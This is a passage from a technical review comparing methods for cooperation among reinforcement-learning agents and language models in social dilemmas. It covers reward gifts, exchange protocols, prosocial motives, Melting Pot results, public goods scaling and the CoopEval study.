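With a token of 1, MATE maintained its level of cooperation only in Harvest under the linear increase. In every other case cooperation fell, sometimes below the level of ordinary learners. A token of 1 is exactly at the limit in the unscaled Prisoner's Dilemma, so any increase in rewards makes it too small. By the end of the exponential decay, it is equivalent to a token of about 55 at the start, far larger than the tokens with which Phan and colleagues' agents began rewarding one another for doing nothing.

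LIO maintained cooperation under every pattern in the four-player Coin Game. In the other games, its cooperation deteriorated significantly, especially under the damped cosine, even though it learns the size of its gifts. One likely reason is the cap on those gifts, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in the Coin Game and 0.25 in Harvest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a gift has to exceed the scaling factor, which passes 3 after 2,000 epochs under the linear increase and is above the cap from the start under the stepwise increase.

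The cap makes LIO's steadiness in the four-player Coin Game harder to explain. When a coin is worth 10, three agents each giving the maximum can offer the fourth only 6 in total for leaving it alone. LIO may have stayed steady because its agents cooperated little to begin with. In Phan and colleagues' runs with constant rewards, LIO agents in this game chose their own color only slightly more often than gifting agents did.

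### Why inequity aversion failed

Inequity aversion never did better than ordinary learning in the Coin Game under changing rewards, and it failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma even with the original payoffs. Altmann and colleagues used weights of 5 for envy and 0.05 for guilt, the values that Hughes and colleagues had found for Cleanup and Harvest.

These weights can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any scale. Guilt of 0.05 is far below the 1/3 needed to stop an agent from defecting against a cooperator, and the strong envy further discourages cooperation. Even if we raise guilt to 0.5, an agent with envy of 5 cooperates only if it expects its partner to cooperate at least 97% of the time.

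The same problem arises in the other games. In the two-player Coin Game, taking the other agent's coin earns 1 and opens a gap of 3, so the guilt weight must again exceed 1/3 to deter this. In two-player Harvest, the payoffs Altmann and colleagues measured give a threshold of (0.9 − 0.3)/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 0.66. A weight of 0.05 was enough with Hughes and colleagues' smoothed rewards, but Altmann and colleagues' payoff table for inequity aversion compares rewards from a single step.

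So the failure is mostly due to the weights. Multiplying every agent's rewards by the same factor also multiplies the envy and guilt penalties by that factor, and rescaling the returns then removes it, just as it does for DRIVE. By that argument, changing the rewards this way should make no difference to inequity-averse agents. Altmann and colleagues report some effect in the Coin Game, which may come from chance or from details of the training. Their experiment doesn't show how inequity aversion would perform with well-chosen weights, and they didn't test the simplest motive, a weight on the other agents' rewards.

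### Agents that break the protocol

DRIVE relies on agents to send requests when they should and to report their averages truthfully. Altmann and colleagues analyze what happens when agents break these rules, but didn't train any that do. With two players, a defector that sends no request keeps its payoff of 0, and its victim keeps −3. The same happens if the victim doesn't reply.

Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent gains no stable advantage, because it gives up the benefits of the exchange. It is hard to see what those benefits are in the two-player game. Two cooperators exchange differences of 0, and a silent agent can still reply to others' requests and collect compensation if they exploit it. Its advantage is limited because the victim, now learning from a reward of −3, will eventually defect too.

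In larger groups, DRIVE penalizes a defector that sends requests if at least one of its neighbors replies truthfully. This works throughout a network only if every agent has a truthful neighbor. Altmann and colleagues describe the result as a gradual loss of cooperation instead of a sudden collapse, but they acknowledge that an agent that always defects and never sends requests escapes punishment.

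False replies are more dangerous than missing ones because an agent that sends a request learns from whatever average its neighbor reports. A neighbor could train the agent to avoid some apples by reporting −10 whenever the agent approached them and replying truthfully the rest of the time. Since an agent uses the lowest reply it receives, one false report of −10 outweighs any number of truthful ones. This conflicts with Altmann and colleagues' suggestion that the method can tolerate false replies as long as most replies are truthful.

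MATE limits this kind of damage because no reply can take away more than one token. Phan and colleagues also tested MATE with one agent that broke the protocol by ignoring it entirely, never sending tokens, or ignoring the replies. In 12-player Harvest, the group did as well as it had when every agent followed the protocol. In the four-player Coin Game, the group cooperated less than before but still more than ordinary learners. These results cover the whole group, so they don't show whether the rule-breaker gained.

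Lost messages had similar effects. In Harvest, where agents exchange tokens only with those they can see, MATE still worked when up to 40% of messages were lost. In the Coin Game, where everyone exchanges tokens with everyone else, cooperation fell when only 10% were lost.

### When a partner stops making mistakes

LIO can get worse at giving rewards even if neither the rewards nor the partner is replaced. In Cleanup, the LIO agent that Yang and colleagues tested began rewarding missed cleaning attempts as well as successful ones once its own partner no longer missed. Nothing then corrected the reward for misses, so further training could change it by accident.

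This does no harm while the same partner keeps cleaning. But a new partner that hadn't yet learned to clean would get rewards for missing and have less reason to aim. Yang and colleagues' test partners followed scripts and didn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show how long the giver would take to relearn the difference.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to keep all agents exploring. When they did this in Escape Room, the gifts stayed correct. If an agent has ten actions and chooses at random 10% of the time, it takes each action at least once every 100 steps on average, so the giver keeps seeing mistakes. However, the giver may reward the partner for one of those mistakes. Around episode 30,000 in Cleanup, an agent that had been cleaning reliably stopped for a while, and Yang and colleagues suggest rewards for wrong actions as a possible cause.

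A fixed motive can't drift in this way, but the policy an agent learns under it can still depend heavily on the agent's training partners.

### Meeting strangers

The largest tests of fixed motives with unfamiliar partners come from Melting Pot, a set of games that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021). Agents train together in a game, then stop learning and play it with agents they have never met. The score is the average extrinsic reward of the agents under test, excluding their new partners.

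Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. Each had a selfish version and a prosocial one, which learned from the average reward of all players and so gave everyone equal weight (*w* = 1). The table shows results for two games, each with two tests. In Bach or Stravinsky, players have to agree on one of two options but prefer different ones. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries ripen faster when more bushes are the same color, and players prefer different colors.

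| Game and algorithm | Selfish, training | Selfish, tests | Prosocial, training | Prosocial, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach or Stravinsky, A3C | 10.8 | 8.3 and 1.7 | 10.2 | 1.9 and 0.9 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, OPRE | 10.4 | 8.9 and 1.3 | 10.6 | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, V-MPO | 7.8 | 1.9 and 2.3 | 8.1 | 0.6 and 2.2 |
| Allelopathic Harvest, A3C | 63.8 | 42.6 and 137.5 | 60.4 | 37.9 and 14.0 |
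| Allelopathic Harvest, OPRE | 61.4 | 36.4 and 140.3 | 92.4 | 50.6 and 39.1 |
| Allelopathic Harvest, V-MPO | 33.1 | 60.7 and 125.5 | 48.5 | 36.2 and 32.8 |

In training, the prosocial agents did about as well as the selfish ones or better, but they did worse in 11 of the 12 tests. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents had met only cooperative partners in training, so they never learned to deal with defectors, who could then exploit them. Prosocial agents also scored lower overall across the games. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents acting at random.

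Part of the gap comes from the scoring. In one test based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single agent joins seven strangers that always cooperate, and it scores highest by exploiting them. An agent that cooperates with them, as its designer intended, scores lower. When Leibo and colleagues measured the strangers' rewards instead, they found higher average rewards with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were games that require close teamwork, which the prosocial agents had failed to learn.

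*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with more than 50 games and 250 tests, training each method three times per game instead of once. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in Cleanup, in two versions of Harvest, and in games based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. The Stag Hunt result differs from that of the first study, where two of the three kinds of prosocial agent scored close to random with strangers. Agapiou and colleagues had changed the algorithms since then and warn that they didn't tune them carefully, so results for single games may not be reliable.

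These experiments don't separate the effect of concern for others from the effect of training partners. Every prosocial agent trained with other prosocial agents and with *w* = 1, twice the threshold in the opening game. A lower weight, or training with some selfish partners, might make agents harder to exploit.

McKee and colleagues' results offer some evidence that variety within a population helps. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. But the agents always played with members of their own population. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a test in which an agent trains with partners that have varied targets, then plays with unfamiliar agents from Melting Pot. The tested agent is selfish, so its score measures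 the value of training with varied partners, not the value of concern for others.

Melting Pot can't test reward gifts in the same way because its strangers have stopped learning. Even a stranger that still learned would respond to gifts only if it were built to count them as reward. With MATE or DRIVE, it would also have to follow the protocol, and a stranger that didn't would be like the rule-breakers described above.

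## What each approach needs in larger groups and with more capable agents

Most of the calculations so far involved two players. A public goods game extends them to groups of any size. Each of *n* players decides whether to contribute 1. The game multiplies the contributions by 3 and divides the result equally among all the players, so each contribution returns 3/*n* to every player and leaves the contributor with a net loss of 1 − 3/*n*. With more than three players, nobody gains by contributing, although each player nets 2 if everybody contributes and 0 if nobody does.

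### Buying contributions

Suppose one self-interested player pays another to contribute. The payment has to exceed the recipient's loss from contributing, which is 1 − 3/*n*, and the payer receives only 3/*n* from the contribution. The payer therefore gains only if 3/*n* > 1 − 3/*n*, which means *n* < 6. With four players, it pays slightly more than 0.25 to gain 0.75. With 100 players, it would have to pay slightly more than 0.97 to gain 0.03, although the contribution is worth 2.97 to the other 99 players combined.

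Those players could jointly provide the reward. If *k* of them contribute equally to it, each gives (1 − 3/*n*)/*k*, so they all gain when *k* is above *n*/3 − 1. At *n* = 100, this takes 33 givers. But each of them gets the same 0.03 if others provide the reward, so each would rather not give unless its own share decides whether the recipient contributes. Rewarding contributions to a public good is therefore also a public good. The fines in Dong and colleagues' analysis failed for the same reason, which *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) calls the second-order free-rider problem.

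LIO avoids part of the problem because it penalizes its agents so little for giving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO giver raised its gift only if 2*β* was greater than *αp*, where *β* is the recipient's learning rate, *α* is the weight on the penalty for giving and *p* is the probability of cooperation. Here, with *n* players, the benefit to the giver is 3/*n* instead of 2. If *β* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.5, *α* must be below 0.0015 for four players and below 0.00006 for 100. Setting *α* to zero creates the opposite problem, because 99 givers who can each give up to 2 could give an agent 198 in a game where its own reward is never more than 3.

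### Built-in concern in the same game

An agent with built-in concern doesn't need reward gifts from others to contribute, but the weight it must put on the others' payoffs depends on whether the designer sums or averages them. A contribution raises the sum of the others' payoffs by 3(*n* − 1)/*n* and their average by 3/*n*. Dividing the contributor's loss by each of these gives the two thresholds below.

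| Needed for a contribution | *n* = 4 | *n* = 12 | *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, above | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Benefit to a lone payer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Players who must share the payment | 1 | 4 | 33 |
| Weight on the sum of others' payoffs, above | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Weight on the average of others' payoffs, above | 0.33 | 3 | 32.3 |

The weight an agent needs to put on the sum of the others' payoffs never exceeds 1/3, but the weight it needs to put on their average grows without limit as the group gets larger. An agent that adds the others' average payoff to its own gives that average a weight of 1, which is enough only in groups of up to five, the same limit as for the lone payer.

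Reward exchange works when each of the *n* players keeps a share *s* of its own reward that is below 3/*n*. That limit is 75% for four players and 3% for 100. Willis and colleagues (2025) point out that at *s* = 1/*n*, every agent is maximizing the group's total reward. For 100 players that share is 1%, so a group of that size must pool nearly everything.

Guilt, the penalty for being ahead, works better in large groups than a weight on the average reward, because a defector always earns 1 more than a contributor. If everyone else contributes, a guilt weight above 1 − 3/*n* is enough, and this threshold stays below 1 for any group size. If only half of the others contribute, the defector is ahead of half as many agents, so the weight must be twice as large.

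A weight on the sum has its own drawback in large groups, where the other players' choices make it harder for an agent to detect the effect of its action. Suppose *w* = 0.5 and every other player contributes at random half the time. With 100 players, contributing raises the agent's reward by −0.97 + 0.5 × 2.97 ≈ 0.52, but the other players' choices make that reward vary with a standard deviation of about 5. With four players, the gain is 0.88 and the standard deviation is about 1.2. The experience needed to detect a gain grows with the square of the noise-to-gain ratio, so an agent in the larger group needs about 50 times as much. Du and colleagues describe the same difficulty in teams that learn from one shared reward, where an agent can't tell from the reward whose action produced it.

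Gifts give the recipient a much clearer signal because it receives them for its own action. If a selfish agent received gifts totaling 1.49 for contributing, it would also gain 0.52, and the others' choices would add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.15.

### Who pays for the incentives

Three evolutionary models from 2026 examine this question in large populations. Their agents follow fixed strategies and tend to copy agents that earn more, so the models test whether a strategy earns more than others, not whether a learning algorithm can find it.

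*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares four strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma: defectors, plain cooperators, punishers and rewarders. Punishers cooperate and pay to fine defectors, while rewarders cooperate and pay to reward others who cooperate. If a fraction *y* of the population defects, a punisher earns less than a plain cooperator by *y* times the cost of imposing a fine, and a rewarder by 1 − *y* times the cost of giving a reward. Rewarding therefore becomes more expensive as cooperation spreads, and punishing becomes less expensive. If fines and rewards each cost 0.6 to give and 10% of the population defects, a punisher earns 0.06 less than a plain cooperator and a rewarder earns 0.54 less.

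They also simulated 10,000 agents on a grid, with an outside institution that could add 1 to the payoffs of chosen strategies. Subsidizing punishers and rewarders together increased cooperation the most. Subsidizing plain cooperators made almost no difference, possibly because the subsidy was too small. An agent gained 2 by defecting against a cooperator in this game, so a subsidy of 1 did not remove the temptation to defect.

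Even the best subsidies needed peer fines and rewards that strongly affected the target's payoff. When a fine or reward cost 0.6 to give, cooperation almost disappeared under every policy if the target's payoff changed by 0.4 or 1. Cooperation improved when the change was 3, though defectors always survived. Punishers increased cooperation more than rewarders did, but rewarders increased the population's total payoff more, since a fine costs both the giver and the target.

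An institution can also pay for contributions directly. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the payment that maximizes total payoff, minus what the institution spends, is either zero or close to the contributor's private loss divided by the share of spending that reaches recipients. In the game above, with groups of 100 drawn from a very large population, the second value is 0.97 if recipients get everything the institution spends, and 0.97/0.8 = 1.21 if a fifth is lost. The optimum is zero when agents copy one another almost at random and jumps to near the second value once they reliably copy higher earners.

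The institution needs money to pay contributors. If it taxed all 100 players 0.97 and paid 0.97 to each contributor, everybody would contribute and still end up with 2, but only if players couldn't refuse the tax. A central planner such as MetaGrad is in a similar position, because no agent can leave the payments to another.

Larger rewards don't solve the problem when individuals have to pay for them. In *Offer of a reward does not always promote trust in spatial games* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an investor can give a partner 1 unit, which becomes 3, and the partner either returns a set fraction or keeps it all. The investor can also pay a little extra for a reward that the partner gets only if it returns the money. An investor that skips the reward earns more than one that pays for it, whatever the partner does.

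Zhang and colleagues simulated 90,000 agents on a grid. An honest partner gives up 1.8 when the return is 60%. At a reward of 2, which cost the investor only 0.1, every investor invested and offered the reward. When rewards were much larger, investors that paid no rewards spread among those that did and benefited from partners the rewards had made honest. Fewer partners then received rewards, so more of them kept the money, and at rewards above 6 some investors stopped investing.

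This could not have happened with zero-sum gifts, where giving a reward of 2 reduces the giver's own reward by 2. The investor gains only 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 from an honest partner, which is not enough to cover the partner's loss.

### What each agent has to compute and observe

In a group of *n* LIO agents, each agent has to work out how its gifts change the learning of the other *n* − 1, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) pairs of giver and recipient. There are 132 pairs for 12 agents and 9,900 for 100. According to *D3C* (2020), LIO is hard to scale or decentralize because each agent needs information about all the others. Yang and colleagues' decentralized version has the same number of pairs.

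*D3C* also casts doubt on part of the evidence for LIO. In a rerun of Yang and colleagues' version of Cleanup, ordinary learners achieved the highest total reward, the opposite of the original result. Apples grow back quickly in this version and agents always face the same way, so the task may be too easy to be a good test of whether gifts help.

In LASE, Kong and colleagues' method, each agent predicts its partners' actions itself, so it doesn't need their policies or learning rules. But it has to estimate the value of all the agents' actions together, and Du and colleagues note that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With five actions each, two agents have 25 combinations and eight have 390,625. A neural network doesn't have to store a value for each combination, but its training will cover only a small part of them.

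Kong and colleagues report that LASE still worked with eight agents in larger versions of Cleanup and a snowdrift game. The snowdrift game is a weak test of whether LASE works in larger groups, because an agent benefits from clearing a drift even if no other agent gives it any reward. Clearing a drift subtracts 4 from that agent's reward and adds 6 to every agent's, however many agents there are, so the agent that clears it gains 2.

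DRIVE and MATE use only messages between neighbors. Altmann and colleagues calculate that the number of messages per agent grows in proportion to the number of other agents, up to 4(*n* − 1) per step. They also argue that a larger group doesn't dilute DRIVE's penalty, because the penalty depends on the worst-off neighbor rather than an average. In the public goods game, the gap between a defector and a contributor is always 1, just above the 0.97 that a defector saves in a group of 100. This margin depends on contributors replying truthfully.

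Built-in motives take very little computation, because an agent adds up or compares *n* − 1 numbers and then learns as usual. These numbers are hard to get outside a simulation, and Mohamed and colleagues' method for estimating them works less well when agents have different bodies or goals.

| Method | What an agent needs besides its own experience | Largest group tested |
|---|---|---|
| Giving as an ordinary action | Nothing | 10 |
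| LIO | Others' actions, policies, learning rules, observations and rewards, or estimates of them | 12 |
| LASE | Others' actions | 8 |
| MATE, DRIVE | Messages from neighbors | 12 |
| Contracts | Agreed terms and somebody to enforce them | 8 |
| Weight on others' rewards | Everyone's rewards, or estimates of them | At least 8 |
| Inequity aversion | Everyone's recent rewards | 12 |
| Homeostatic coupling | The partner's internal state, or signs of it | 2 |

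These are the largest groups tested in the experiments described so far, and the methods did not necessarily succeed at those sizes. LIO and inequity aversion were tested with 12 agents only as baselines in Altmann and colleagues' Harvest experiments. Yang and colleagues tested LIO with at most five agents. None of the learning experiments comes near 100 agents, and the evolutionary models reach tens of thousands only because each agent on the grid plays with four neighbors.

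Homeostatic coupling has the largest gap. With several partners, the designer would again have to choose whether to add up or average their drives. If an agent adds them up, a large group's needs could outweigh its own. With *w* = 0.5 and 99 partners as hungry as the agent, the partners' needs would make up 49.5 of the 50.5 units of its total drive.

### Payments between language models

The agents discussed so far start out knowing nothing about their game. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can read the rules and reason about what other players will do. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *CoopEval*: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points.

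The models played four games. The Prisoner's Dilemma was the opening game of this report with 3 added to every payoff. The second was a public goods game with three players. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting the other. In the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds.

Besides the plain games, the researchers tested four mechanisms:

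- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and see each partner's recent history. A fuller version adds the history of the partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its rules in advance.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does.

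For mediation and contracts, each model drafted a proposal and the players voted on which to use. After the vote, players could still decline to delegate to the mediator or to accept the contract. Tewolde and colleagues ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that earn more.

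| Mechanism | Average score | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts worked best in the mixed population. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts can all support cooperation between rational players, so the large differences in results come from how the models used them. Reputation did badly partly because models often defected against partners with no history. They cooperated even less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round.

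In the public goods game, contracts can encourage contributions that no player would gain from buying alone. Contributing lowered a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raised each of the other two players' payoffs by 0.5, so a player who paid for another's contribution could at best break even. A contract can instead fine players who don't contribute, and if everyone contributes, no payments are needed. Of the contracts that models proposed for this game, 94% made contributing at least as good for a player as not contributing, whatever the others did.

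These payments also avoid the delay that makes learned gifts difficult. A model can read the terms and respond in the same game, so nobody has to predict how a gift will change the model's learning. But the payments were binding, and the researchers left voluntary gifts for future work, so the results don't show that capable agents would keep paying without enforcement.

The groups had only two or three players. Contracts that need everyone's agreement get harder to reach as groups grow. If each player independently accepts a good contract 95% of the time, all players accept it 86% of the time in a group of three, but only 0.6% of the time in a group of 100.

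The gains from contracts were also unequal. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, Claude 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. A model would earn 1 if everybody cooperated, and it can score higher by receiving payments or by defecting against a cooperator. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, although this mostly stopped mattering once less cooperative models had lost users. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may bargain differently.

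### Language models with prosocial motives

*CoopEval* can't show how built-in concern would perform, because every model had instructions to care only about its own points. A direct test would tell the same models to maximize their own points plus *w* times the other players' points. The payoff tables predict when this should work without any mechanism:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, *w* has to exceed 1/2.
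- In the Traveler's Dilemma, a player whose partner names the top price needs *w* above 1/3 to match it instead of undercutting.
- In the Trust Game, the second player gives up 10 to bring the investor 10, so *w* has to exceed 1.

An agent that cares only about the total would be indifferent in the last case, because sharing the proceeds doesn't increase them.

Tewolde and colleagues cite other attempts to make language models more prosocial, which give models a prosocial persona, prompt them to consider the long term, or fine-tune them (train them further) on moral decisions. They object that all of these depend on users or companies choosing to install the motive, and that such motives may not survive competition, since pressure to score well in one-shot dilemmas favors defection. Willis and colleagues earlier made the same objection to built-in motives, which concerns whether anybody would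 use a prosocial model rather than whether the model would cooperate.

GPT-4o's results suggest what could happen to a cooperative model among selfish ones. It cooperated about half the time in three of the four plain games and averaged −0.13, less than it would have earned if all players had defected. In the simulation of users switching models, the other models displaced it. But GPT-4o had the same selfish instructions as the others, and in some games its reasoning identified one action as better, yet it still chose at random to "stay unpredictable." Its losses show that cooperating unconditionally can lower an agent's payoff among capable agents, but they don't come from concern for others.
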